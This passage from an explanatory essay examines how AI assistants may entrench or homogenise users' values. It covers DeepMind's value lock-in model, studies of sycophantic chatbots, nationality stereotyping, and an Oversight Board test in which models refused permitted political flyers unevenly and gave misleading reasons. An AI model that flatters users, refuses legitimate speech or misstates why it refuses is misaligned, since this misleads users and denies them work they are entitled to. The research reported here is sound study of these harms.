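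The trap follows from the assumption that people judge an assistant only by whether it agrees with them. A real user might also notice that her colleagues reacted badly to emails it wrote. Tomašev and colleagues describe a loop in which trust increases use and use increases influence, but their basic equations leave out the last step, because α stays the same however often she uses the assistant.

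### Shocks, lock-in and slower institutions

The simulations had 1,000 users, each with an assistant. Every set of values had 60 numbers, 40 for values that matter across society and 20 for the values of a local group. As α rose, users ended up further from the best values for their conditions and scored lower.

The researchers also changed conditions suddenly and measured how long the population took to regain 90% of its earlier score. Recovery took much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. In a separate run of 150 steps with a very large shock, users with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with α = 0.5 were still far behind at the end and still using their assistants heavily.

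Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in, a state in which values stop changing because a system keeps returning people to earlier ones. The term is too strong for a single shock, since they also prove that the effects of any shock eventually fade in their basic model. With the default settings, about 37% of the gap remains after 120 steps when α is 0.5, and about 6% when α is 0.1. Users slowly catch up after one shock, but they never would if new shocks kept arriving before they had recovered.

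Conditions also depend partly on what people value, because laws and workplaces adapt to public opinion. In another version of the model, E moves towards the population's average values at a rate κ. If outside pressures alone would move E by v per step, it now moves by only:

v / (1 + κ(1 + α/λ)/w)

With κ = 0.1 and the other numbers as before, society changes by 0.005 per step without the assistants' pull and by 0.0025 with it. The assistants now slow change in society itself as well as people's adjustment to it.

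### A weaker pull after a change

To remedy this, Tomašev and colleagues propose letting α vary. The assistant weakens its pull when the user is far from E and restores it once she has caught up. In a simulated shock, this freed a user whom a constant α of 0.8 had held back.

When only α varied, the assistant's picture of her values stayed close to her old ones, so when its pull returned, the assistant drew her partly back toward them. Raising λ as well during the change largely solved this problem, because the assistant then learned her new values as she adopted them.

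Both adjustments require the assistant to know how far the user is from E, which nobody can measure directly. Tomašev and colleagues say that a real system would need proxy signals. One might be a user's report that her colleagues seemed surprised by her deference, but a single reaction is ambiguous. They also warn that rapid relearning could make the assistant swing back and forth. If it updated after every conversation, it might mistake a user's bad week for a lasting change in her character.

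### Is there a best set of values?

The model's most important assumption is that at any time some set of values, E, suits people best. Norms often help people coordinate, and someone who misses a change can be worse off. But many coordination problems have several equally good solutions. In Centola's naming experiment, for example, any name would have worked as long as everyone chose it.

Even where E exists, moving towards it may not be good. Tomašev and colleagues do not claim that E is morally right, and they acknowledge that their model treats a harmful shift, such as the erosion of human rights protections, like any other. If a community began to demand that wives keep quiet about violence, a woman who resisted would be maladapted under the model, yet an assistant that held her to her earlier values might protect her.

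There is better evidence that AI can influence people. Tomašev and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In another study, GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about its audience. In a third, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

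These experiments support an α above zero, but they don't show that assistants pull people towards their own past values. In the conspiracy study, the AI moved people away from beliefs they already held. There is also some evidence that assistants' pictures of people can be out of date, since models' pictures of whole countries lagged by several years. But an assistant with a memory could update its picture of one user much faster.

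The model also keeps the same people throughout the simulation. Much moral change happens as younger generations replace older ones, and young people have no earlier values of their own for an assistant to preserve.

### Agreeing with the user

An agent that adapts to whatever users say avoids holding them back, but it may end up flattering them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed people's actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not in the wrong in 51% of these cases.

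The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds, and some of them got a flattering version. This group rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other participants did, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the final version of the study in *Science*, with 2,405 participants across three experiments, and found that even one conversation could reduce willingness to repair a conflict.

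This supports part of the trust trap, since people trusted a model more for agreeing with them. It also suggests how flattery could weaken norms. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or how that person saw the conflict. Someone who has embarrassed her manager needs to know how he sees it, because the norm consists partly of what he and her colleagues expect of her.

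Flattery can be hard to distinguish from cultural adaptation. Cheng, Lee and colleagues took their human answers from Reddit and professional columnists, and note that these probably reflect American norms. An agent that judges a user less harshly than an American columnist would may be correctly applying the norm of the user's culture. A developer could run a check similar to Isley and colleagues', having the other person in the dispute tell the same story and seeing whether the agent changes sides. Newer models may do better, since the two in their test did not favour the storyteller by default.

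### Treating a nationality as a character

An agent can also adapt to a user's country and ignore what she has said about herself. If she says that she is Japanese and works at a start-up where junior staff tease the founder, it may still advise her never to contradict a senior colleague. Nationality is weak evidence about one person, since people in the same country often disagree, even though advice based on it can look culturally sensitive.

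The basic DeepMind model has the same weakness because it places each user in a single local group. An extension lets a user belong to several groups with different weights. Suppose the best value for open criticism is 1 in her firm and 0 in her country, and that the firm accounts for 80% of the pressure on her and the country for 20%. If she learned from both, she would settle at 0.8, but an assistant that knew only her nationality would work from 0.

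An agent that repeats a stereotype could also help make it true. The Saudi experiment corrected men's false beliefs about what their peers approved of. An agent could do the reverse by telling many users that people in their country still disapprove of something that most people there privately accept, which would give each user a reason to keep quiet.

To avoid this, an agent can present a national pattern as a guess and defer to what the user knows. For example, it could say, "Many Japanese firms expect juniors to raise objections privately. Is yours like that?" This gives her the useful information without assuming what she is like.

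### Official limits on speech

An agent that learns a government's restrictions as if they were a local norm may apply them to people they don't cover. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models for this in March 2026. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, and one of the models was Meta's Llama. The others came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

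The Board chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, it made seven requests about four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. It repeated every request five times in English from an internet address in Australia and collected 13,524 responses.

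| Request | Refused for permissive places | Refused for restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| A critical protest flyer or satirical limerick | 14% | 34% |
| A yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| An argument for violence or a satirical poem about it | 94% | 92% |

Refusal rates differed significantly between permissive and restrictive places only for requests for critical material, and the gap varied a lot by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of these requests for permissive places and 59% for restrictive ones, while Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%. Grok 4 Fast refused none for either group, so the gap is avoidable.

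Some refusals gave misleading reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined all five requests for a flyer against Saudi Arabia's crown prince, once explaining that it couldn't criticise "any other specific political leader". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia.

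The Oversight Board could not determine the cause, but biased training data, safety training and deliberate restrictions could all contribute. Local law cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, which has strong protections for speech, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to say that users should support permissive governments, so they did not simply favour repressive ones. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive places, but usually because of the danger.

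The study used few prompts and covered only ten places, and the developers have since released newer models. It also tested the models directly rather than through the companies' apps, and did not examine what responses users in the restrictive countries receive.

Government restrictions on speech could enter a model through its training text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that prompts in Chinese drew more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders than the same prompts in English. They also found that models favoured governments more in the languages of countries with less media freedom, though this cross-country comparison alone cannot prove that censorship is the cause. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives an example from the study. When asked in English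 whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had intentionally tried to influence chatbots.

An agent that infers norms from what people write may mistake fearful silence for approval. A user in Bangkok needs to know that she could go to prison for a flyer about the king, and an agent can warn her without treating the law as a norm she must share. A user in Brisbane faces no such law at home, so the agent has no reason to cite it in refusing to help her with the same flyer.

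### Do shared defaults make norms more alike?

Personal assistants need not make people more alike. In the DeepMind model, if conditions stop changing, each assistant's picture of its user comes to match her, and the assistant stops influencing her. But developers build their own values into an agent, and everyone who uses it gets the same ones.

Tomašev and colleagues represent the developer's values as a fixed point that attracts every assistant's picture. Suppose two groups live in steady conditions, where the best value is +1 for one and −1 for the other, and the developer's value is 0. If α = 0.2, w = 0.1, and each assistant's picture moves towards the user and the developer's value at the same rate, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5. They end up half as far apart as their best values are, even though they never meet.

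The developer's value is unlikely to lie in the middle, because models' default norms resemble the norms they attribute to the United States or Australia. Switching to another company's agent may not help much, since different models tend to make the same mistakes.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe how a shared agent could also spread a false belief. In their model, many users and one AI try to estimate the same unknown quantity. The AI learns from the users' beliefs and reports back a combined estimate. Each user treats the report as fresh evidence, although it already contains her own earlier opinion, so she counts that opinion twice. If the AI gives each user's belief a weight a, each user gives the AI's a weight b, and there are n users, the group becomes locked into a wrong answer whenever:

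n × a × b > 1

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The model concerns questions with a true answer, such as how many people approve of something, so a population could become certain that a norm has wide support when it doesn't. The result depends on users never correcting for the double counting, and Qiu and colleagues note that people may give each voice less weight as a group grows.

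They also looked for signs of this in 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages were. After each of three model updates, the trend in variety turned downwards on their main measure. But over the whole period, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they followed the most active users individually, the decline after updates was not statistically significant on the main measure (p = 0.07). People who all ask about abortion may also still disagree about it, so a narrower range of topics doesn't show that values have narrowed.

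Experiments give clearer evidence of influence, but only over short periods. If thousands of people wrote with the same opinionated model, the shift in views found in the co-writing experiment could make their views more alike. A flattering agent could instead leave their disagreements intact, because it agrees with everyone.

No study has yet followed a real norm through years of heavy AI use. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters chatbot replies for randomly chosen users. Researchers could then compare how views change among those users and among people who receive the usual replies.
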